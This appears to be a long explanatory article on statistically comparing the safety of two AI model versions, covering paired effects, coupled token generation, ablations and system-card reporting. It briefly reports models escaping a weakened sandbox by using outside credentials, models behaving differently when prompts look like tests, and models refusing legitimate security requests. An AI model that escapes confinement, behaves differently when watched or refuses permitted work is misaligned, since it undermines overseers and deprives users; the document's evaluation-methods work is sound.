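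| Comparison | Unsafe or borderline unsafe | Relative fall | Relative fall in "unsafe" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training to safe-completion training | 13% to 10% | 23% | 33% |
| o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | 15% to 10% | 33% | 50% |

In both comparisons, the rate of responses with the worst rating fell by a larger proportion than the rate of unsafe responses overall, and rounding can't explain the difference. The worst failures therefore seem to have declined faster than failures overall, at least for this kind of prompt.

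OpenAI ran the study on its own models with automated graders it designed, so an independent replication would be valuable. Safe completions also tend to include warnings and harmless alternatives, and their careful tone could mislead both the automated graders and the human reviewers.

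## Can we know what the other version would have done in a particular case?

When a model gives someone a harmful response, people naturally ask whether the newer version would have refused. Suppose the old version gave the response in the equal-shift case, on one of the risky prompts. An evaluator can send that prompt to both versions thousands of times and learn that the probability of harm is 0.60 for the old version and 0.55 for the new one, an effect of −0.05. But the new version's responses to the same prompt vary, so the evaluator still doesn't know what that version would have done on that occasion.

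The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds also apply to a single prompt. The probability that both versions would be harmful on the same occasion is at most 0.55 and at least 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15. Dividing these bounds by 0.60, the old version's probability of harm, shows that between 25% and 92% of its harmful responses would also have been harmful under the new version. The new version might therefore have prevented anywhere from 8% to 75% of them. More samples would confirm the two probabilities but not narrow this range.

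The range is much smaller when the new version nearly always behaves the same way. On the 100 prompts that the concentrated version repaired, the harm probability fell from 0.60 to 0.10, so at most 17% of the old harmful responses would have remained harmful. If a filter blocks every response to a prompt, we know it would have blocked any particular one.

### Giving both versions the same random numbers

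We can make the question more definite by asking what the new version would have written with the same luck. A language model writes one token at a time, and chance enters only when a sampler picks the next token. In Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, two models share the random numbers that their samplers use. The samplers follow the Gumbel-max method, which Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had applied to a single model in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*:

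1. The model calculates a probability pₜ for every token t in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far.
2. The sampler draws a random number uₜ for every token from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long upper tail.
3. The sampler adds uₜ to ln pₜ and picks the token with the largest sum.
4. The model adds this token to the text, and the process repeats.

Sampling with Gumbel noise selects each token t with probability exactly pₜ, so each version's responses are as varied as usual. Coupling changes only which old response is paired with which new one. In practice, the evaluator runs both versions with the same random seed.

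Suppose that harm depends on a single choice between complying and refusing, and that the noise happens to be 1.20 for complying and 1.50 for refusing:

| | Old: comply | Old: refuse | New: comply | New: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Shared noise | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Sum | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

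The old version complies and the new one refuses, so with this noise the new version would have prevented the harm.

### No new harm, by assumption

Gumbel-max sampling has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the old version picked token A, and compare A with another token B. If

p_new(A) / p_old(A) ≥ p_new(B) / p_old(B)

then the same noise can't make the new version pick B. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that picks A when the probabilities of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4. If they change to 0.7 and 0.3, the model must still pick A.

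In the choice between complying and refusing, refusal became more likely. Stability therefore implies that whenever the old version refuses, the new one does too, and no case becomes newly harmful. But other ways of relating the two versions' luck fit the same probabilities:

| Relation between the versions' luck | Both harmful | Newly harmless | Newly harmful | Share of old harmful responses that remain harmful |
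|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 92% |
| Independent | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 55% |
| As opposed as possible | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 25% |

In every row, the old version is harmful 60% of the time and the new one 55% of the time, so no experiment on their responses can determine which row is right. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, point out more generally that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but differ on what would have happened in a particular case. The zero in the first row comes from the choice of sampler, which for this prompt amounts to assuming monotonicity, meaning that no case got worse. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that stability isn't always appropriate and needs a justification specific to the application.

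The software does not provide this justification. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, is a Gumbel-max sampler, so a developer who had recorded the seed could rerun the conversation on the new version and see what it writes with that seed. But the seed has nothing to do with the user or the request, and the new version would probably have run with a different one.

The zero also disappears when there are more than two options. Suppose the old version refuses with probability 0.30, gives a safe answer with probability 0.10 and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.60, and the new version does so with probabilities 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55. Harm falls by the same 0.05, but refusals fall much more steeply, so stability allows a refusal to become a harmful answer. With shared Gumbel noise, this happens 8% of the time, and 78% of the old harmful responses remain harmful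 instead of 92%. The result for a harmful response therefore depends on how each version divides its harmless responses between refusals and safe answers.

Many deployed models also sample only from the most probable tokens. Chatzi and colleagues point out that this can break stability even when the sampler uses Gumbel noise.

### What coupling is good for

Coupling is more useful for measuring the average difference between two versions, because that doesn't depend on how their luck is related. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that

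variance with independent noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance

where the variances are those of the difference between two single responses, and the covariance is between the two scores under shared noise. If the versions tend to succeed and fail together, coupling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of responses.

For the prompt with harm probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, the variance falls from 0.4875 to 0.0475 if harm depends on one choice, so the evaluator would need about a tenth as many responses. This best case is artificial, because with a single choice the evaluator could read the probabilities from the model.

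The savings were smaller in real tests. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in computer science. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 0.034. For more similar models, it needed up to 75% fewer. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and coupling made no difference. Coupling should work well for two versions of one model, although the study didn't test safety training or harm scores.

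Coupling also changes how to estimate the effect variance. The earlier formula subtracts sampling noise as if the two versions' noise were independent. In the equal-shift case with ten coupled responses per prompt, the real noise would be about 0.005 if harm depended on one choice, but the formula would subtract 0.021. The estimated effect variance would then be −0.016, although the true value is zero. The evaluator should instead estimate the noise from how much the coupled differences vary within each prompt, and subtract that.

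### When coupling changes a ranking

Coupling can alter the ranking of models in contests where a judge picks the better of two responses. With two models, one model's rate of wins minus its rate of losses stays the same when each response is simply good or bad, because coupling removes equal numbers of wins from both sides and turns them into ties. With three or more, the order can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts and three models:

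| Model | Chance of the better response (prompt 1, prompt 2) | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.48, 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.50, 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model A moves from last place to first. The coupled ranking seems preferable here because A gives the better response most often on average (70% of the time, compared with 69% for B and 69.5% for C).

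The change was much smaller in practice. GPT-4o judged responses from six Llama models to 500 questions from a public chat platform, with ten seeds per question. With independent noise, the 8-billion-parameter model tied for first with a copy that stores its parameters at lower precision. With shared noise, the original came first alone, with an average win rate of 36.7% compared with 35.6%, and no two models swapped places.

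Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that randomness may confound the usual rankings. Another interpretation is that the two win rates measure different things. The independent rate is how often one model's response beats a separately generated response from another, which is closer to what users experience. The coupled rate removes differences due to luck. A developer who wants to know whether harm fell can avoid the problem by comparing average scores.

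### Counterfactual texts

Usually nobody has saved the random numbers used to generate a harmful response. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to infer this noise from the text. At each position, the observed token must have had the largest sum of noise and log-probability. Their algorithm samples noise values that satisfy this condition, then runs the changed model with them. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so repeating the process gives a range of counterfactual texts instead of a single one.

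They applied the method to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B before and after several kinds of modification. One modification edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Of the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome. This edit was the most precise of the modifications, but it also affected unrelated text. When the models continued the openings of random Wikipedia sentences, the original and counterfactual texts typically differed by 10–15%.

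Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, is closer to safety training. In one example, Llama 3 called a man an Egyptian weightlifter, while the counterfactual text from the tuned model called him a squash player, even though the tuning had no obvious connection to his sport.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such drift to small differences that accumulate. Once the two versions produce different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and the noise for the fiftieth token may apply mid-sentence in one and at the start of a new paragraph in the other. Stability applies to single tokens and guarantees nothing about whether a whole response is harmful. For a response of several hundred words, the shared noise may therefore be of little help in determining whether the new version would have caused the same harm.

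The method also requires both versions to have the same vocabulary, because each random number belongs to a particular token. If a new version splits words differently, there is no natural way to match its tokens to the old version's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to work character by character, but this requires approximations that could change how the models perform.

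### The user reacts to the response

In a conversation, the user's next message depends on what the model just wrote. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions, the old version gives a vague outline, and the user asks for the missing temperature and gets it. If an evaluator replays both messages to the new version and it refuses the first request, the second message refers to an outline it never gave. After a refusal, the real user might have given up, rephrased the request or gone to another model.

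Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how a developer can learn from ordinary conversations. They treat each exchange as an experiment with one participant, because chance partly determines which response the user sees. The developer records a second response that the model could have given and its probability relative to the one the user saw. If the probabilities are unavailable, the developer can sample several more responses and count how many have the feature of interest, such as a friendly tone.

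With these records, a developer can estimate the average effect of such a feature on what users do next, even if some relevant facts about the users were not recorded. For example, the developer could find out whether users rephrase a dangerous request less often when a refusal includes an explanation. The estimate would include the effects of anything else that tends to accompany explanations in the model's responses.

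However, the developer never observes how a user would have reacted to the second response. The method gives averages over many users and can't reconstruct one conversation. It also depends on the model sometimes giving each kind of response to similar requests, so data from the old version can't show how users would react to a kind of response that the old version never gives. Randomly assigning whole conversations to the two versions solves this last problem, but it also gives only averages.

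### Was it the safety change?

Comparing two releases measures the effect of everything that changed between them. To isolate the effect of the safety change, the developer needs an ablation, a comparison in which only that component differs, such as OpenAI's controlled experiment with safe-completion training.

Ablations of large models are expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate their results without training a second model. They define the effect of a training stage as

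τ = performance of the final model − performance if the stage's updates had not occurred

The imagined alternative skips that stage of training but keeps all the later ones. The method approximates how each update in the stage would carry forward through the later training, adds up these effects, and calculates how much they change the model's performance on a given input. The developer can then reuse the result for other inputs. In the experiments, which included image classification and toxic text detection, the method identified stages in which models had learned misleading associations.

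This approximation could help a developer decide which stages to investigate, but it assumes that small changes add up in a simple way. A long stage that substantially changes the model's behavior may violate that assumption, so an important claim about safety training still needs an actual ablation.

Another weakness of a single ablation is that training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which would differ if the developer trained the model again. Changing only the random seed produced negative flips in Xie and colleagues' text classifiers. If each training run randomly raises or lowers a prompt's harm probability, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect variance between two runs of the same training method would be 0.02, nearly as large as in the concentrated case.

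If the developer only wants to know whether this new model is safer than this old one, that variation is part of the difference between them. To claim that the training method fixes the responses to some prompts and not others, the developer needs several training runs with each method. Averaging the scores from five runs of each would reduce the chance variation in the example to 0.004.

### Test prompts and real prompts

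People also change what they ask once they learn how a version behaves. Someone who gets a refusal may try again with different wording, which adds risky prompts to the traffic. Under the equal shift, average harm is 0.05 + 0.50 × the share of risky prompts. If that share rose from 20% to more than 30%, average harm would be higher than before, even though every prompt had become safer.

Attackers adapt even more. Mitra's tailored prompts drew harmful responses from the Gemma models roughly three to four times as often as a fixed set did. Measuring the effect on each prompt requires a fixed test set, but that set can't show how attackers will respond to the new version.

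A model may also behave differently if a prompt looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied this in a pilot with 20 tasks. They wrote each task in two ways and introduced it as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. Each model answered every combination seven times, which gave 840 responses per model. The judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, didn't see the introduction. The table shows the rate under the evaluation wording minus the rate under the live-user wording, in percentage points:

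| Model | Refusals | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B base | −10.7 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −19.6 | +17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −7.1 | 0.0 |

OLMo 3 Instruct gave fewer harmful responses when prompts were worded as an evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B gave many more. Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi 3.5 mini also refused less often with this wording. A test could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

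The comparison between the two OLMo models is the most relevant here, because the Instruct model is the base model after further training. That training raised refusals by 33.6 points under the evaluation wording but by only 18.6 points under the live-user wording. An evaluator who used only the evaluation wording would therefore have found an effect nearly twice as large as under the live-user wording. However, the base model's responses were much longer and often didn't answer the request directly, so the two models' refusal rates may not be fully comparable.

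The evidence is limited because it comes from only 20 tasks. OLMo 3 Instruct's refusals rose by 4.3 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Its harmful responses fell significantly (p = 0.02), but only six tasks showed any difference, and 29 of the model's 48 harmful responses came from one task. When Llama Guard replaced the first judge, the result for OLMo 3 Instruct was in the same direction, but most of the differences between model families were no longer significant. The words "safety evaluation" might also make a model more cautious because they mention safety, whether or not the model treats the prompt as a test.

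### Controls in which nothing relevant changes

Burnat and Davidson planned to test whether the introduction changed a model's behavior more than ordinary rewording did, but left this for a larger study. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why such a control matters. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

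The control should involve a change of about the same size as the edit of interest. When Llama 3.1 8B decided whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its decisions, and those that altered 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the edit by the number of tokens altered.

They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical decisions by two Llama models. Of 120 tests against matched paraphrases, only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five involved colorful language and the smaller model. Resampling the original prompt was not a sufficient control. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 showed more change than sampling noise could explain, but in 12 of those 14 the change was not clearly larger than the change caused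 by a paraphrase.

A strict control could hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect them. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more than after a paraphrase. The method also detected a small gender bias in how a model guessed people's occupations. The medical study's null results still don't prove that gender has no effect, because the study used only 100 descriptions and some paraphrases may change a description's meaning, which would make the control too strict.

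For a comparison of model versions, different controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Two sets of responses from the old version | Sampling noise and inconsistent judging |
| The old version on reworded prompts | Sensitivity to wording |
| The old training method, run again with a new seed | Chance in training |
| The old version after equally long training on unrelated data | Side effects of any further training |

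The last control is the closest equivalent of a matched paraphrase, and developers have good reason to include it. Richter and colleagues' versions of Llama 3, for example, became more toxic after training on unrelated tasks. If safety training made a model less toxic on some prompts through a similar side effect, developers who compared it with the untouched old version would credit the safety data with an improvement that other data could have produced.

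## How large must a comparison be, and what should it report?

Before collecting any responses, an evaluator has to decide how many prompts to use and how many times to send each one. With n prompts and K responses per prompt from each version, the estimated average effect has the variance

Var(average effect) = (V + (W_old + W_new)/K) / n

where V is the effect variance and (W_old + W_new)/K is the sampling noise. More responses reduce only the sampling noise, while more prompts reduce both terms. A fixed number of responses therefore measures the average best if each one goes to a different prompt. To measure the effect on a particular prompt, only more responses to that prompt help.

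The table shows four ways to spend 10,000 responses per version. The errors for the average effect are for the concentrated version, and the others are for the equal shift:

| Prompts × responses | Standard error of average effect | Standard error of effect variance | Standard error of effect on one risky prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.0050 | no estimate possible | 0.70 |
| 5,000 × 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0031 | 0.49 |
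| 1,000 × 10 | 0.0067 | 0.0012 | 0.22 |
| 200 × 50 | 0.0116 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |

The last design measures the effect variance most precisely, but only for the 200 prompts it includes. If 1% of possible prompts trigger the same dangerous fault, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. A thousand prompts with ten responses each is a reasonable compromise.

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect an average effect of size δ:

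n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (V + (W_old + W_new)/K) / δ²

For a test at the 5% level that detects the effect 80% of the time, the squared term is 7.85. In the concentrated case, with ten responses per prompt, detecting the drop of 0.05 takes about 140 prompts. If the effects varied as much but averaged only −0.01, detecting the change would take about 3,500 prompts. Collecting more answers per question can also help when the number of questions is fixed. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

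### Detecting uneven effects

Suppose that half the prompts of each kind improve by 0.10 and the other half don't change. The average effect is −0.05, and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, or 5 points. To find out whether an evaluation could detect this, we need the standard error of the noise-corrected effect variance when the shift is uniform. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large on every prompt, it is approximately

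√(2/n) × (W_old + W_new)/K

Under the equal shift, the noise term is 0.0208 with ten responses, so the standard error of the estimated effect variance is 0.00093 with 1,000 prompts and 0.0021 with 200. An effect variance of 0.05² = 0.0025 would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero with 1,000 prompts and 1.2 with 200.

This approximation is too optimistic because the noise isn't equally large on every prompt. It is about 3.5 times as large on the risky prompts as on the others, so a fifth of the prompts cause most of the error. For independent yes-or-no responses, the exact variance is easy to calculate. With a = p_old(1 − p_old) and b = p_new(1 − p_new) for each prompt, the squared standard error is

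(1/n) × average of [2(a² + b²)/(K(K − 1)) + 4ab/K²]

This calculation ignores the tiny error from estimating the average effect, and gives standard errors of 0.00115 with 1,000 prompts and 0.0026 with 200. The effect variance is therefore only 2.2 standard errors from zero with 1,000 prompts and 1.0 with 200. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the uneven effects about two times in three with 1,000 prompts and one time in four with 200. When harm is very rare, a handful of prompts produce nearly all the noise and even the corrected calculation becomes unreliable, so simulating the planned evaluation is safer.

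Doubling the number of responses per prompt (K) lowers the smallest standard deviation that a test can detect by about 30%, while doubling the number of prompts (n) lowers it by only about 16%. This is because the smallest detectable standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, but only to the fourth root of 1/n.

Sending the noisiest prompts more often also helps. If each risky prompt got 18 responses and each of the others got 8, the total would still be 10,000 per version, but the standard error would fall by about a fifth. An earlier model's scores can show which prompts are likely to be noisy. Larsen found that simple features of a prompt, such as its length and whether it contained words like "bomb", partly predicted which refusals were unstable.

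Larsen recommends collecting one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This advice is meant for finding a prompt's majority label, and following it would give far too few responses to study how effects vary.

### When is a change uniform enough?

Failing to find uneven effects does not establish that the shift is uniform. With 200 prompts and ten responses each, the test fails to detect variation about three times in four when the standard deviation of the effect across prompts is as large as the average effect.

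An evaluator who wants to claim that a change was nearly uniform needs an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the effects vary by more than a tolerable amount, and the evaluator tries to reject it. For example, if the largest tolerable standard deviation is 0.05, the evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the effect variance and claims near-uniformity only if that limit is below 0.05² = 0.0025.

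Passing this test takes a lot of data. Even a perfectly uniform shift would pass only about one time in five with 200 prompts and ten responses to each. With 1,000 prompts, it would pass about two times in three with ten responses to each, and about 99% of the time with 20.

A limit on the standard deviation is not enough on its own, because the effects would also have a standard deviation of 0.05 if 1% of prompts became more dangerous by 0.50 and the rest stayed the same. The evaluator should also choose the largest tolerable rise for each category of prompts and check that the category's upper confidence limit is below it. The tolerable rise should be smaller for biological weapons than for song lyrics, since a rise of three points matters more for weapons.

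An evaluator who requires every category to pass doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. If one category became too dangerous, the evaluator would wrongly clear the whole set only if that category passed by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. But small categories often fail even when nothing is wrong. With 50 prompts and ten responses to each, a category with the usual share of risky prompts and no change in harm would meet a three-point limit only about 40% of the time.

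A comparison may find no cases of the most severe harms. If none of N independent responses is severely harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/N. Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts would give a limit of 0.03% if all 10,000 were independent. But if some prompts always fail and the rest never do, the nine extra responses per prompt add no information, and the limit is 0.3%.

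### Similar prompts count for less

The calculations so far treat the prompts as unrelated. If the change affects a whole cluster of rewordings or translations of one prompt in the same way, the average effect is less certain than calculated.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests with ten rewordings each, and the concentrated version repaired ten of those requests in every wording. The variance of the average effect is then V/100 + noise/1,000, because the noise is still independent for each prompt. The standard error is 0.016, more than twice the 0.0067 we would calculate by treating the prompts as unrelated.

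The size of this correction varies between test sets. Miller found that it nearly doubled the standard error of a single model's score on MGSM, which has each mathematics question in several languages, but added only about 10% on RACE-H, a reading test. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the correct standard errors were 1.4 to 2.1 times the uncorrected ones. When comparing two versions, the correction depends on whether similar prompts show similar changes between versions, not just similar scores.

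Clusters don't cause false alarms in the test for uneven effects, as long as each response gets its own random draws. Under a uniform shift, the measured differences vary only because of noise, even between rewordings. However, an effect variance measured on 100 requests generalizes less reliably to other requests than one measured on 1,000. When evaluators divide prompts into an exploration set and a reserve, they should keep each cluster in one set. Otherwise the reserve will contain rewordings of prompts they have already examined.

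### A protocol in order

The following steps combine these calculations with the earlier methods:

1. **Fix the prompts.** Choose the harmful and harmless prompts, their categories, their clusters and the weight of each category. Set aside a random half of the clusters in each category.
2. **Fix the outcome and scale.** Choose the judge and its instructions, and score harm, refusal and coherence separately. Decide whether "uniform" refers to probability, proportion or log-odds.
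3. **Fix the thresholds.** Write down the largest tolerable standard deviation of the effects, the largest tolerable rise in each category and the limit on severe harm. Calculate how many prompts and responses are needed to test them. If the evaluator wants to stop early, choose a sequential test now.
4. **Run the old version against itself.** Collect two sets of responses on the schedule planned for the real comparison and apply the whole analysis. The average effect and effect variance should both be close to zero.
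5. **Sample both versions.** Use the settings that users will get, and alternate between the versions. Have people check a blind sample of the judge's labels from each.
6. **Estimate the effects.** Report the average effect, the effect variance, the shares of prompts that improved and worsened, the effect in each category and the risk from severe responses and repeated attempts, all with confidence intervals.
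7. **Confirm on fresh prompts.** Repeat the main tests on the reserved clusters.

The shares in step 6 need new responses, because with only ten per version, about a fifth of the prompts would seem to have become more dangerous under the equal shift. The evaluator can use the first ten responses per version to find candidate prompts, collect 50 new responses per version for each candidate, and count only the changes that remain significant after correction for multiple tests. This count is roughly a minimum because it can still miss small changes.

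For the four-case example, step 4 takes 20,000 responses and step 5 another 20,000. If that costs too much, the evaluator can reduce the total to 30,000 by using the first set from the old version in both steps, as long as they collect all three sets together.

### What developers publish

Recent reports from developers contain parts of this information, most often averages and categories. Anthropic gave margins of ±0.29 and ±0.43 percentage points when it compared the harmless-response rates of Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. If these are 95% margins, the improvement in an unpaired comparison is 1.49 ± 0.52 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio of the two margins is almost exactly what we would get by treating all responses as independent. If the test set contained clusters or repeated responses, the margins would be too narrow.

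Anthropic's newer cards describe changes by category. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, the harmless-response rate on single-message requests was slightly lower than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. If these differences are larger than the noise, they are good evidence that the effect was not uniform.

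Category results also show how much an average depends on the choice of prompts. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives overall harmless-response rates of 97.84% for Mythos Preview and 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the gap came from a newly added category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed over 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 under 5%. This difference of more than 20 points lowered the average by only 1.4 points, so the category must have made up about 7% of the test or less. Without this category, the two models would have looked almost equally safe.

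Some cards also compare refusals of harmful and harmless requests. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, among the models tested as agents, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. Readers need the log-odds of both rates to tell whether either pattern was more than a general change in strictness.

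Other developers' formats make comparison harder. In its April model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reports violation rates to two decimal places for two configurations of the model, but none for an earlier version. Both rates are 0.00 on ordinary harmful chat requests. True rates of 0.1% and 0.4% would both round to 0.00, so a fourfold rise between versions might not show. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the disallowed-content tests use deliberately challenging prompts, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

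Small differences in these reports are often indistinguishable from chance. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The improvement over Mythos 5.1 is clear, but with one run per scenario, the difference from Opus 5.5 is about a third of its unpaired standard error. Detecting a true difference that small 80% of the time would take about 120,000 scenarios per model without pairing.

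System cards also tend to compare a new model with several others, which makes false alarms more likely. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair at the 5% level, at least one pair differed significantly 19% of the time. A correction for the number of comparisons reduced this to 4%.

Figures from live use need even more caution. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. The company says the safeguards are equally robust. The drop could mean that the filters wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests, that they missed more attacks, or that users asked for different things. Running both sets of filters on the same labeled requests would separate these explanations.

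Some of the missing information would take very little space. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters, the paired difference with its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores. With a few more figures, readers could answer most of the questions about uniformity themselves:

| To find out | A reader needs |
|---|---|
| Whether average harm changed | Both averages and the paired standard error |
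| How much the effect varied | The variance of the paired differences and the sampling noise |
| Where harm changed | The size, effect and standard error of each category |
| Which prompts got worse, and the risk from repeated attempts | Counts for every prompt |

With the two figures in the second row, for example, readers could calculate the effect variance without seeing a single prompt.

### Should developers release results for every prompt?

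*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each test item with the exact test conditions, the model's responses and their scores. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record stores the original item separately from the input the model received, and includes the model's configuration. A common format like this would let outsiders match prompts across versions and check that the settings were the same.

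Item-level data can reveal problems that averages hide. One task in the bAbI benchmark is meant to test deduction by asking, for example, which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups largely followed the correct answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals each model tended to name. A harm benchmark could have a similar flaw, for instance if its scores mostly reflected how models react to one alarming word.

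The most obvious objection to publishing the prompts is that they can end up in training data (contamination). A new version might then learn to refuse the published prompts while remaining just as dangerous on similar ones, and the paired effects would show a large but misleading improvement. The paper argues that publishing test items helps developers filter them out of training data and helps outsiders detect misuse. But this works only if developers do the filtering, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. The paper's other suggestions are stronger: keeping some prompts private, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication.

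According to the paper, developers already have the responses, so they don't need to run the models again, but they do have the extra work of converting, checking and uploading the data. Maintaining a shared archive also takes continuing effort from many groups.

Publishing the prompts and answers from a harm evaluation is riskier than publishing those from the capability tests in the paper's examples, because prompts that draw dangerous answers are working attacks and the answers may contain dangerous instructions. Developers could avoid most of this risk by publishing a table that omits the text of both. Each row would give an anonymous prompt number, the prompt's category and cluster, and the number of responses, harmful responses and refusals under each version. If each prompt kept its number in later releases, readers could follow it across several versions.

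Such a table would be enough to calculate the average effect, the effect variance, the category effects and the risk from repeated attempts. Verified researchers would still need access to the text to check the judge's accuracy and the quality of the prompts.
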